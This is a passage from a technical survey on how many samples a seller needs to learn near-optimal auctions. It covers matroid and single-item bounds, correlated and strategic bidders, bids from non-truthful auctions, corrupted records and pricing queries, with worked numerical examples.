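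Under a matroid constraint, lowering some bidders' values never pushes out a winner whose value stayed the same. If values are lowered one group at a time, each step can therefore lose only payments from that group. A suitable division leaves at most about $\log(n/\varepsilon)$ winners in any group on almost every profile, so the revenue at risk in one step is of order 1, up to a logarithm, instead of $k$. Each step is allowed to lose $\varepsilon/k$, and detecting a loss that small takes about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the auction. Telling apart the group's value distributions before and after the step takes about $Nk/n$ samples. If that is more than $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, the loss can't exceed $\varepsilon/k$. This holds once $N$ is about $nk/\varepsilon^2$.

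Chen and colleagues get the same bound for all downward-closed constraints by comparing thresholds directly, which also removes three logarithmic factors.

### Values without a cap

For one item, Guo and colleagues give bounds under each of the usual assumptions about values. The errors are multiplicative except in the first row. The last column gives $B$, the highest value that matters as a multiple of the optimal revenue. In the first row, $B$ is that value itself.

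| Values | Samples per bidder | $n=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In [0,1], additive error | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 | 1 |
| In $[1,H]$ | $nH/\varepsilon^2$ | $1{,}000H$ | $H$ |
| Monotone hazard rate | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 | order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Regular | $n/\varepsilon^3$ | 10,000 | $8/\varepsilon$ |

Myerson's auction for the lowered distribution achieves all four bounds. Before this work, the best upper bounds were larger by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ in every row.

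All four upper bounds come from the formula $nB/\varepsilon^2$. The argument behind it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are. The divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average, over draws from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the draw's likelihood under $P$ to its likelihood under $Q$. Guo and colleagues use the symmetric version, which adds the divergences in both directions. If this sum is $D$, nobody can reliably tell $P$ from $Q$ with fewer than about $1/D$ samples.

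1. By strong revenue monotonicity, the seller earns at least the optimal revenue for a distribution $F^-$, which is the true distribution $F$ lowered by about twice her margin. It remains to show that $F^-$ has nearly the same optimal revenue as $F$.
2. Once the proof caps the rare high values and sets the lowest ones to 0, the divergence between $F$ and $F^-$ is about $1/N$ per bidder and $n/N$ in total. Telling them apart takes about $N/n$ samples.
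3. Anybody can estimate an auction's revenue to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum by running it about $B/\varepsilon^2$ times.
4. An auction that earned noticeably more on $F$ than on $F^-$ would tell them apart in that many runs, so none exists when $N/n$ is larger than $B/\varepsilon^2$.

A result of Devanur and colleagues implies that, for regular distributions, capping values at $8/\varepsilon$ times the optimal revenue reduces revenue by at most half the permitted error. The third factor of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from this cap.

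The lower bound for regular values shows that the factor is necessary. In its construction, one bidder always has value 1.5. Each of the others has one of two types and exceeds a price $v$ with probability $1/(n(v-1))$ for $v$ below $1+1/\varepsilon$. With $n=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, such a bidder's value reaches 11 once in a hundred draws. From 11 upwards, his virtual value is 1 or 2, depending on his type, so the seller must know the type to decide whether he should beat the bidder with 1.5. But the types differ only above 11, where their densities differ by about a tenth. Telling them apart takes about 100 draws above 11, and therefore about $100\cdot100=10{,}000$ samples.

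The lower bound for a monotone hazard rate is weaker than it appears in the table. It is $n/\varepsilon^2$ divided by $\ln^2 n$, and its proof uses distributions that take only whole-number values. For continuous distributions, Guo and colleagues' construction gives only about $n/\varepsilon^{3/2}$, with the same power of $\varepsilon$ as for one bidder, so a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

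### Bounds that use no auction theory

*Generalizing Complex Hypotheses on Product Distributions* drops the auction altogether. In it, Guo and colleagues consider $n$ independent quantities, each with at most $m$ possible values, and any class of functions of them with results between 0 and 1. With about

$$\frac{nm}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

samples, the average of every such function on the product empirical distribution $\hat F$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its true average, for all functions at the same time. This includes the revenue of every truthful auction, even the one that memorises recorded profiles, once the seller scales revenue to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the class plays no part, because $\hat F$ is itself close to $F$.

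Each possible value contributes about $1/N$ to the squared Hellinger distance, however rare or common it is. If a value has probability $f$, its share of the samples, $\hat f$, is off by about $\sqrt{f/N}$, and its contribution is of order $(\hat f-f)^2/f$. There are $nm$ values in all, so the squared distance is of order $nm/N$, and $\sqrt2\,H$ falls below $\varepsilon$ once $N$ is of order $nm/\varepsilon^2$. The proof also uses a concentration inequality for random vectors to show that the total rarely exceeds its average by much. For some problems, no method can succeed with fewer samples, up to the factor $\log(1/\delta)$.

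An auctioneer who rounds values for a single item to multiples of $\varepsilon$ has $m=1/\varepsilon$, and so needs $n/\varepsilon^3$ samples. Level auctions need about as many, but proving that takes a detailed analysis of thresholds and ties, while the proof for rounded values relies only on the fact that rounding loses little revenue. For rank $k$, the grid spacing and the permitted error, as a fraction of the highest possible revenue, both shrink to $\varepsilon/k$. This gives $nk^3/\varepsilon^3$ samples for every constraint of rank $k$, the same number as counting tables of rounded records gives.

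For problems with strong monotonicity, a second theorem gives a bound of $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, with no limit on the number of possible values. It covers the single-item auction, the prophet inequality and Pandora's problem. In the prophet inequality, a gambler sees $n$ random rewards one after another and must take or refuse each on the spot. In Pandora's problem, a searcher pays to open boxes with random rewards and keeps the best one found. Earlier bounds for the prophet inequality were $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $n/\varepsilon^6$.

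This generality makes the bound looser when there are several winners. The theorem treats total revenue as one number between 0 and its maximum, so for $k$ copies it gives a bound of $nk^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The matroid bound is smaller by a factor of $k$ because it uses the fact that a mistake about one bidder doesn't change what the others buy.

### How the error falls for one fixed distribution

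The bounds so far are worst-case. For one item and one buyer, Hanneke and colleagues give the rate at which the expected loss falls as $N$ grows when the distribution is fixed. The rate depends on which values can occur and on whether some finite price achieves the optimal revenue. They leave auctions with several bidders to later work.

| Buyer's distribution | Loss after $N$ samples |
|---|---|
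| Finitely many possible values | falls exponentially in $N$ |
| Separate points, such as whole cents, and some price is optimal | falls almost exponentially |
| Bounded values | falls faster than $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Any values, and some price is optimal | falls almost as fast as $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Finite optimal revenue that no price achieves | can fall arbitrarily slowly |

The constants in these rates depend on the distribution, so a seller who doesn't know it can't use the rates to tell how many samples are enough. Each rate is essentially the best possible for its class of distributions. For example, when values are bounded, the loss always falls faster than $1/\sqrt N$, but no particular faster rate holds for every distribution.

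Suppose the buyer's value is 3 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. A price of 3 earns 1.2 on average and a price of 1 earns 1. A seller who charges whichever price earned more on her samples chooses wrongly only if at most a third of them are 3s. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most 1.2 per cent for 500 samples and 0.014 per cent for 1,000. If the probability of a 3 were just above one third, however, she would often choose the wrong price even with 1,000 samples. Every sample size $N$ has such hard distributions, so the worst-case loss for values in $[1,H]$ falls only like $\sqrt{H/N}$.

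The worst-case rate over regular distributions is $N^{-1/3}$, but for any fixed regular distribution with an optimal price, the loss falls almost as fast as $N^{-1/2}$. A bidder who accepts a price $p$ with probability $1/(p+1)$ belongs in the last row, because revenue approaches 1 as the price rises but never reaches it. Even in that row, the seller's loss tends to zero as $N$ grows if she charges the price up to $\log N$ that earns the most revenue on the samples.

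Without such a precaution, the seller's revenue may never converge to the optimum, as with the heavy-tailed bidder whose best price is 2. Hanneke and colleagues show that this can happen even when the buyer's value is always 1 or a power of 4 and a price of 1 is optimal. To get the almost exponential rate, the seller picks the highest recorded price that earns more on the records than every lower one by a margin that shrinks as records accumulate.

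### The methods compared

The table below omits constants and logarithms. Values lie in [0,1] and the error is additive, except in Cole and Roughgarden's row, where values come from regular distributions and the error is multiplicative. The numbers are for $n=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, with $k=5$ wherever the formula contains $k$. "Efficient" means that the seller can learn the auction in polynomial time if she can quickly find the best allocation for given virtual values.

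| Method | Constraints | Samples per bidder | Example | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best price on the samples | one bidder | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 | yes |
| Empirical auction without the top records (Cole and Roughgarden) | one item | $n^{10}/\varepsilon^7$ | $10^{17}$ | yes |
| Lowered revenue curve, identical bidders (Roughgarden and Schrijvers) | matroids, position auctions | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, from the shared distribution | 10,000 | yes |
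| Level auctions (Morgenstern and Roughgarden) | matroids | $nk^3/\varepsilon^3$ | 1.25 million | no known algorithm |
| Level auctions with fixed numbers (Morgenstern and Roughgarden) | any family of winning sets* | $nk^4/\varepsilon^3$ | 6.25 million | no known algorithm |
| Rounded auction (Gonczarowski and Nisan) | one item | $n^4/\varepsilon^3$ | 10 million | yes |
| Rounded auction (Gonczarowski and Nisan) | any family of winning sets | $n^2k^6/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 billion | yes |
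| Rounded samples (Devanur and colleagues; Gonczarowski and Weinberg) | any set of allocations | $nk^3/\varepsilon^3$ | 1.25 million | yes |
| Lowered distribution (Guo and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | matroids, downward-closed | $nk/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,000 | yes |
| Lowered or plain empirical distribution (Chen and colleagues) | any set of allocations* | $nk^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 25,000 | yes |

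\* The seller must be allowed to serve nobody.

For one item, Syrgkanis's analysis gives the same bound of $n/\varepsilon^3$ samples for level auctions, but the guarantee holds only on average over the samples. Chen and colleagues credit Gonczarowski and Nisan with a bound of $nk^2/\varepsilon^3$ samples for general constraints. The figures in the table are larger because they come from the counting arguments in the proofs.

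Among the efficient methods, learning the auction for the lowered distribution takes about $N\log N$ steps per bidder, while Gonczarowski and Nisan's single-item search takes time that grows with the square of a much larger $N$.

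## When the records are not independent samples of true values

Every sample size so far is based on the assumption that each record is a bidder's true value, independent of the other bidders' values and drawn from the same distribution as new bidders' values. Real records may not fit this assumption. Bidders' values may rise and fall together. Bidders may bid below their values because they expect the seller to use their bids against them later, or because the auction that produced the records rewarded doing so. Some records may be wrong or out of date. A shop that posts prices records only sales and refusals, not values.

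### Correlated bidders

Suppose Anna and Ben always have the same value, which is 2 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. A seller who keeps a separate list for each of them finds that 60 per cent of each list is 2s, so the virtual value is 2 at the high value and −0.5 at the low one. Her auction therefore sells only to a bidder who bids 2, at a price of 2. If she pairs every value on Anna's list with every value on Ben's, at least one bid is 2 in 84 per cent of the pairs, so she expects to earn 1.68, which is more than the item's average value of 1.6. She actually earns 1.2, while a second-price auction without a reserve earns 1.6.

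Two steps of the earlier proofs fail here. Recombined records are no longer distributed like true profiles, and Myerson's identity no longer holds, because it requires the threshold set by a bidder's rivals to be independent of his value. To check for this problem, the seller can run her auction on fresh profiles in their original pairings and compare the revenue with her forecast. With independent values and enough records the two figures are close, but here the revenue is 1.2 and the forecast is 1.68.

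If the seller knew the correlation exactly, she could exploit it. Crémer and McLean showed in 1985 that she can usually extract the full value of the item. Yang and Bei (2021), in *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Valuations from Samples*, study how many records this takes with one bidder and an outside signal, such as another bidder's bid. Suppose the bidder's value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a signal that is low or high matches it 60 per cent of the time. The seller offers the item at a price that depends only on the signal, and the bidder must accept or refuse before he sees it. To leave both types of bidder with nothing, the two prices must satisfy

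$$0.6\,p_{\text{low}}+0.4\,p_{\text{high}}=1,\qquad 0.4\,p_{\text{low}}+0.6\,p_{\text{high}}=2,$$

so $p_{\text{low}}=-1$ and $p_{\text{high}}=4$. The seller pays the bidder 1 when the signal is low and charges him 4 when it is high. She earns 1.5 on average, which is everything, while a single fixed price earns at most 1.

A small estimation error can cost the seller most of her revenue. If she estimates the probability of a match at 58 per cent instead of 60, she sets the prices at −1.625 and 4.625. A bidder with value 2 then expects to pay 2.125 and refuses, and her revenue falls from 1.5 to about 0.44. Yang and Bei's algorithm protects against this by lowering each value slightly before computing the prices. Lowering both values by 0.15 makes the high bidder willing to take part again and gives revenue of 1.35.

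The number of records needed depends on the number $K$ of possible values, the probability $\eta$ of the rarest one, and the strength $\sigma$ of the correlation. Here $\sigma$ is a lower bound on the singular values of the matrix of signal probabilities, and it is 0.2 in the example. To earn a $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of the full value, the seller needs at least on the order of $K/(\eta\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ records, and about $K^2/(\eta^3\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ are enough, up to logarithms. For the example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, these formulas give 10,000 and 80,000 records, but the theorem with its constants requires 99 million at $\delta=0.05$. With $n$ bidders, the number of records needed is polynomial in $K$, although there are $K^n$ joint profiles.

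Weaker correlation requires more records because the benchmark stays the same until the correlation disappears. A seller who knew that the signal matched exactly 51 per cent of the time could still earn 1.5, though with more extreme prices. If it matched exactly half the time, she could earn only 1. No fixed number of records can distinguish these cases for every strength of correlation, and Albert et al., in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*, prove that the sample complexity is infinite when the correlation is arbitrary. For a finite list of candidate distributions, *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) shows that using samples to guess the right candidate may fail, but that a single extended Crémer–McLean auction extracts the full value under every candidate. The number of samples it needs is the number of candidates minus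 the dimension of the space they span. For example, it needs one sample for three candidates when one is a mixture of the other two.

Few people would run such an auction. In the example, a bidder sometimes pays 4 for an item worth 1 to him. *Lookahead Auctions with Pooling* (2022) calls the Crémer–McLean auction highly impractical and points out that taking part is worthwhile only on average over the other bidders' values.

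The lookahead auction is a simpler option if no bidder may ever lose by taking part. The seller picks as tentative winners the bidders who would win if she maximised total value. She then offers each of them the higher of the lowest bid that would still have got him picked and the revenue-maximising price given everyone else's bids. *Approximate Revenue Maximization in Interdependent Value Settings* (2014) proves that this earns at least half the optimal revenue under any matroid constraint, however the values are correlated. But the seller must know each tentative winner's value distribution given the others' exact bids, which is hard to estimate because exact bids rarely repeat in the records. Yang and Bei list the sample complexity of this auction as unknown.

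Uniform convergence doesn't need independence, so a seller with correlated records can still evaluate level auctions on the profiles as they occurred, though the best level auction may no longer be nearly optimal. Huo, Zheng and Wu, in *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Value Distributions*, use machine learning to train an auction on historical data while keeping it strategy-proof.

### Bidders who expect the seller to keep their bids

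A truthful auction makes honest bidding optimal only within that auction, so a bidder who expects to return may gain by bidding low. If the recorded bids are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the seller charges 10. If the bidder whose value is 10 had bid 8, she would have charged 3, and he would have saved 7 on every later purchase. The samples then no longer come from the value distribution, so the proofs fail at their first step. The seller may notice that regular customers bid less than similar one-time customers.

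Deng, Lavi and colleagues (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, measure how much such a bidder can achieve. All $N$ records come from one distribution, a bidder controls $m$ of them, and the seller uses the best price on the samples with a guard $c$, so she ignores prices that too few samples reach. Their measure is the largest fraction by which he can lower the price, averaged over the other bidders' records. The guard must be at least $m/N$, so that his own records can't set the price by themselves. Up to constants, the measure is at most

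$$\frac{m\log^3N}{\sqrt N}\ \text{ for a monotone hazard rate},\qquad \frac{H^{8/3}m^{2/3}\log^2N}{N^{1/3}}\ \text{ for values in }[1,H].$$

Both bounds go to zero slowly. With $m=1$ and a constant of 1, the first exceeds 1 until $N$ reaches about 24 million. It is uninformative for smaller samples, because no bidder can lower a price by more than 100 per cent.

The influence of one record can't fall faster than about $1/\sqrt N$ for bounded values. Suppose a value is $H$ with probability $1/H$ and 1 otherwise, so that prices of 1 and $H$ earn the same on average. The number of records at $H$ varies by an amount of order $\sqrt N$ from one set of samples to the next. With probability of order $1/\sqrt N$, the two prices earn such similar revenue on the records that changing one record switches the choice from $H$ to 1. The gap between this lower bound and the upper bound of $N^{-1/3}$ was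 still open when they wrote.

Deng and colleagues turn the measure into a two-phase procedure. The seller first runs $T_1$ truthful auctions that don't depend on any data, such as second-price auctions without a reserve. She then computes one reserve price from all the bids and uses it for the rest of the $T$ auctions. A bidder who takes part in at most $m_2$ later auctions gains at most $m_2H$ times the measure by lying in the first phase, if the others are honest. Lengthening the first phase makes lying less profitable but loses more revenue. With $T_1$ of order $T^{2/3}$, the bound on the gain from lying falls like $T^{-2/9}$ and the fraction of revenue lost falls like $T^{-1/3}$. For a million auctions, this means 10,000 in the first phase, a gain of order 0.05 and a loss of order 1 per cent. These figures omit logarithms and constants, and the bound on the gain also grows like $H^{11/3}$.

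Deng and colleagues compare this with earlier methods that use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect the result. One such method limits a bidder's gain from lying to about $1/\sqrt T$, but only for lies in the current round, while the two-phase bound also covers a bidder who keeps lying in later rounds. The privacy methods require bounded values.

The result requires bidders to share one distribution, so that each supplies a small part of a common pool. Myerson's auction for bidders with different distributions needs a separate list for each bidder. If one returning customer supplies a whole list, $m$ equals $N$ and no guard protects the seller. Deng and colleagues also leave open the case of regular distributions with very heavy tails, where a guard large enough to deter manipulation loses revenue.

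### Bids from auctions that are not truthful

Many auctions charge the winner his own bid. If Anna and a rival both have values uniform on [0,1], each bids half his or her value in equilibrium. A seller who reads these bids as values thinks that nobody would pay more than 0.5, and sets a reserve of 0.25 instead of 0.5. She knows the payment rule that produced the records, so she has no trouble noticing the problem, but correcting it is harder. If a bid of $b$ wins with probability $G(b)$, a bidder with value $v$ chooses $b$ to maximise $(v-b)\,G(b)$, so

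$$v=b+\frac{G(b)}{g(b)},$$

where $g$ is the density of $G$. As with virtual values, samples give a poor estimate of a density. Bids also change when the auction changes, so records from one auction don't show how people would bid in another.

Hartline and Taggart (2016), in *Sample Complexity for Non-truthful Mechanisms*, design auctions in which the seller uses only the rank of each bid among other bids from the same population, so the seller does not need to recover the bidders' values.

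1. Draw $T-1$ recent bids from each bidder's own population, and find the rank of his bid among them.
2. Replace his bid with a score fixed in advance for that rank.
3. Serve the allowed set with the highest total score, and charge each winner his bid.

The best score for a rank is the average virtual value of a bidder with that rank. Suppose Anna's value is uniform on [0,1], Ben's is uniform on [0,2], and $T=4$.

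| Rank | Anna's score | Anna's chance of winning | Ben's score | Ben's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3/4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

Anna therefore competes with three bids from people like herself for winning chances of 3/4, 1/2, 0 and 0. A contest for ranked prizes among bidders from the same population has a unique equilibrium, in which those with higher values bid more. Ranking the bids therefore ranks the values, whatever Ben's population looks like. This auction earns about 0.51 with $T=4$ and about 0.58 with $T=9$, compared with 0.646 for Myerson's auction. In general, the fraction of revenue it loses is at most of order $(n/T)^{1/3}$.

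The seller needs only one average per rank to choose the scores. She can estimate these averages from earlier bids in any auction of this family whose ranks have different chances of winning. The number of bids she needs is polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The method covers any family of winning sets, including the public project, where methods for downward-closed families don't work. When winners pay their bids, the revenue guarantee assumes bounded, regular values. The same guarantee holds for a version in which all bidders pay their bids, win or lose.

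For step 1, the seller also needs fresh bids from the same auction every time she runs it. An advertising exchange that runs many auctions at once has them, but a government selling one licence does not. The guarantee also assumes that bidders play the equilibrium, both in the old records and in the new auction.

*Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (2025) has a mediator recommend bids that bidders have an incentive to follow. About $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples of true values are enough to learn such recommendations for first-price and all-pay auctions.

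### Corrupted or outdated records

Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021), in *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions*, consider one item and records from an altered distribution. The alteration can be arbitrary as long as it changes the probability that a value exceeds any given price by at most $\gamma$. This also covers a market that has drifted by at most that much since the seller collected her records.

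Collecting more records doesn't protect against corruption. Suppose a bidder's value is exponential with mean 1, so that the best price is 1 and earns about 0.37. Someone then replaces the lowest 1 per cent of the records with 100. A price of 100 now appears to earn slightly more than 1, but a real bidder accepts it with probability $e^{-100}$. The lowered distribution from earlier doesn't protect the seller, because its margin shrinks to zero as the number of records grows.

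Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis correct for this by subtracting both $\gamma$ and the sampling margin from every selling probability. They then raise the result to the lowest distribution above it that is regular, or has a monotone hazard rate, whichever the seller assumes. The true distribution has that shape and lies above the lowered one, so it still dominates the raised one. The seller then runs Myerson's auction for the raised distribution.

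They justify the raising step by the planted records, but with one bidder the subtraction is enough. Let $Q(p)$ be the true probability that the bidder accepts a price $p$. With unlimited records, the lowered probability lies between $Q(p)-2\gamma$ and $Q(p)$, so the price that maximises revenue under the lowered probabilities has a true expected revenue of at least $p\,(Q(p)-2\gamma)$ for every $p$.

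- With a monotone hazard rate, the best price sells with probability at least $1/e$, so the seller loses at most a fraction $2e\gamma$.
- With a regular distribution, the best price may sell very rarely. A price that sells with probability at least $\sqrt\gamma$ earns at least $1-\sqrt\gamma$ of the optimum, and the subtraction costs at most another $2\sqrt\gamma$ of it, so she loses at most about $3\sqrt\gamma$.

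At 1 per cent corruption, these losses are at most 5.4 per cent for a monotone hazard rate and 30 per cent for regular distributions. Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis prove that no method can improve on the orders $\gamma$ and $\sqrt\gamma$. With $n$ bidders the corruptions add up, so the loss is of order $\sum_i\gamma_i$ for a monotone hazard rate, up to logarithmic factors, and at most $5\sqrt{\sum_i\gamma_i}$ for regular distributions. With ten regular bidders and 1 per cent corruption each, the second bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. About $1/\gamma^2$ records per bidder are enough to reach these limits.

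The seller has to supply $\gamma$ herself. She can compare her records with a small trusted batch, but 400 trusted records determine the selling probabilities only to within about 7 percentage points, so she can miss smaller corruptions. The distance also depends on how many records are wrong, not on how wrong they are. If a bidder's value is always 1 and every record is 1.01, the distance is at its maximum, although each record is off by only 1 per cent. This guarantee may therefore not cover widespread bid shading.

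### Sales and refusals instead of values

A shop that posts prices learns only whether each customer bought. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* studies a seller who faces one buyer at a time and can collect data through both samples and pricing queries. A sample shows a buyer's full value. In a pricing query, the seller picks a price and observes whether a new buyer accepts it. She may use all earlier results to choose the next price or to decide whether to query or sample next.

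Queries alone can't guarantee a $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of the optimal revenue, even for uniform distributions inside [0,1], because the seller doesn't know the scale of the values. If they lie far below every price she tries, she sees only refusals and learns almost nothing. One sample fixes this by giving her a rough idea of the scale. The problem doesn't arise with additive error and values in [0,1], because the seller can lose only a little revenue when values are tiny.

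The table gives the number of observations for each family, up to constants and a factor of $\log(1/\delta)$. The quasi-MHR and quasi-regular families are broader versions of the MHR and regular families.

| Distribution | Samples only | Queries after one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone hazard rate (MHR) | $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Regular | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
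| Quasi-MHR | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Quasi-regular | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

These bounds are tight up to constant factors, and those in the samples-only column remove the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ factor that separated the earlier upper and lower bounds.

Samples have an advantage over queries under a monotone hazard rate because their errors in estimating revenue at nearby prices largely cancel. Queries at two prices involve different buyers, so their errors don't cancel, and the seller has to estimate the revenue at each price to within $\varepsilon$, which takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ queries.

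For regular distributions, the algorithm first uses the sample and a few queries to estimate the optimal revenue to within 10 per cent. This narrows the candidate prices to a range whose top is about $1/\varepsilon$ times its bottom. Dividing the top price by 1, 2, 3 and so on gives about $1/\varepsilon$ candidates, one of which is nearly optimal. The seller discards the highest candidates if they clearly earn too little, then compares the prices one third and two thirds of the way along the list. Because the revenue curve is concave, she can drop the third of the list beyond the worse price, and she repeats this until one price is left. Measuring a price that sells with probability $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ queries, and each round needs fewer queries as the list shrinks.

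For regular and MHR distributions, combining samples with queries helps little. A seller with a small constant fraction of the samples she would need without queries still needs as many queries, up to a constant factor, as a seller with one sample. Only the quasi-MHR family allows a gradual trade-off, in which $\varepsilon^{-(2-c)}$ samples are paired with $\varepsilon^{-(2+c)}$ queries for any $c$ between 0 and 1. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, 1,000 samples reduce the number of queries from a million to 100,000, and 10,000 samples make queries unnecessary.
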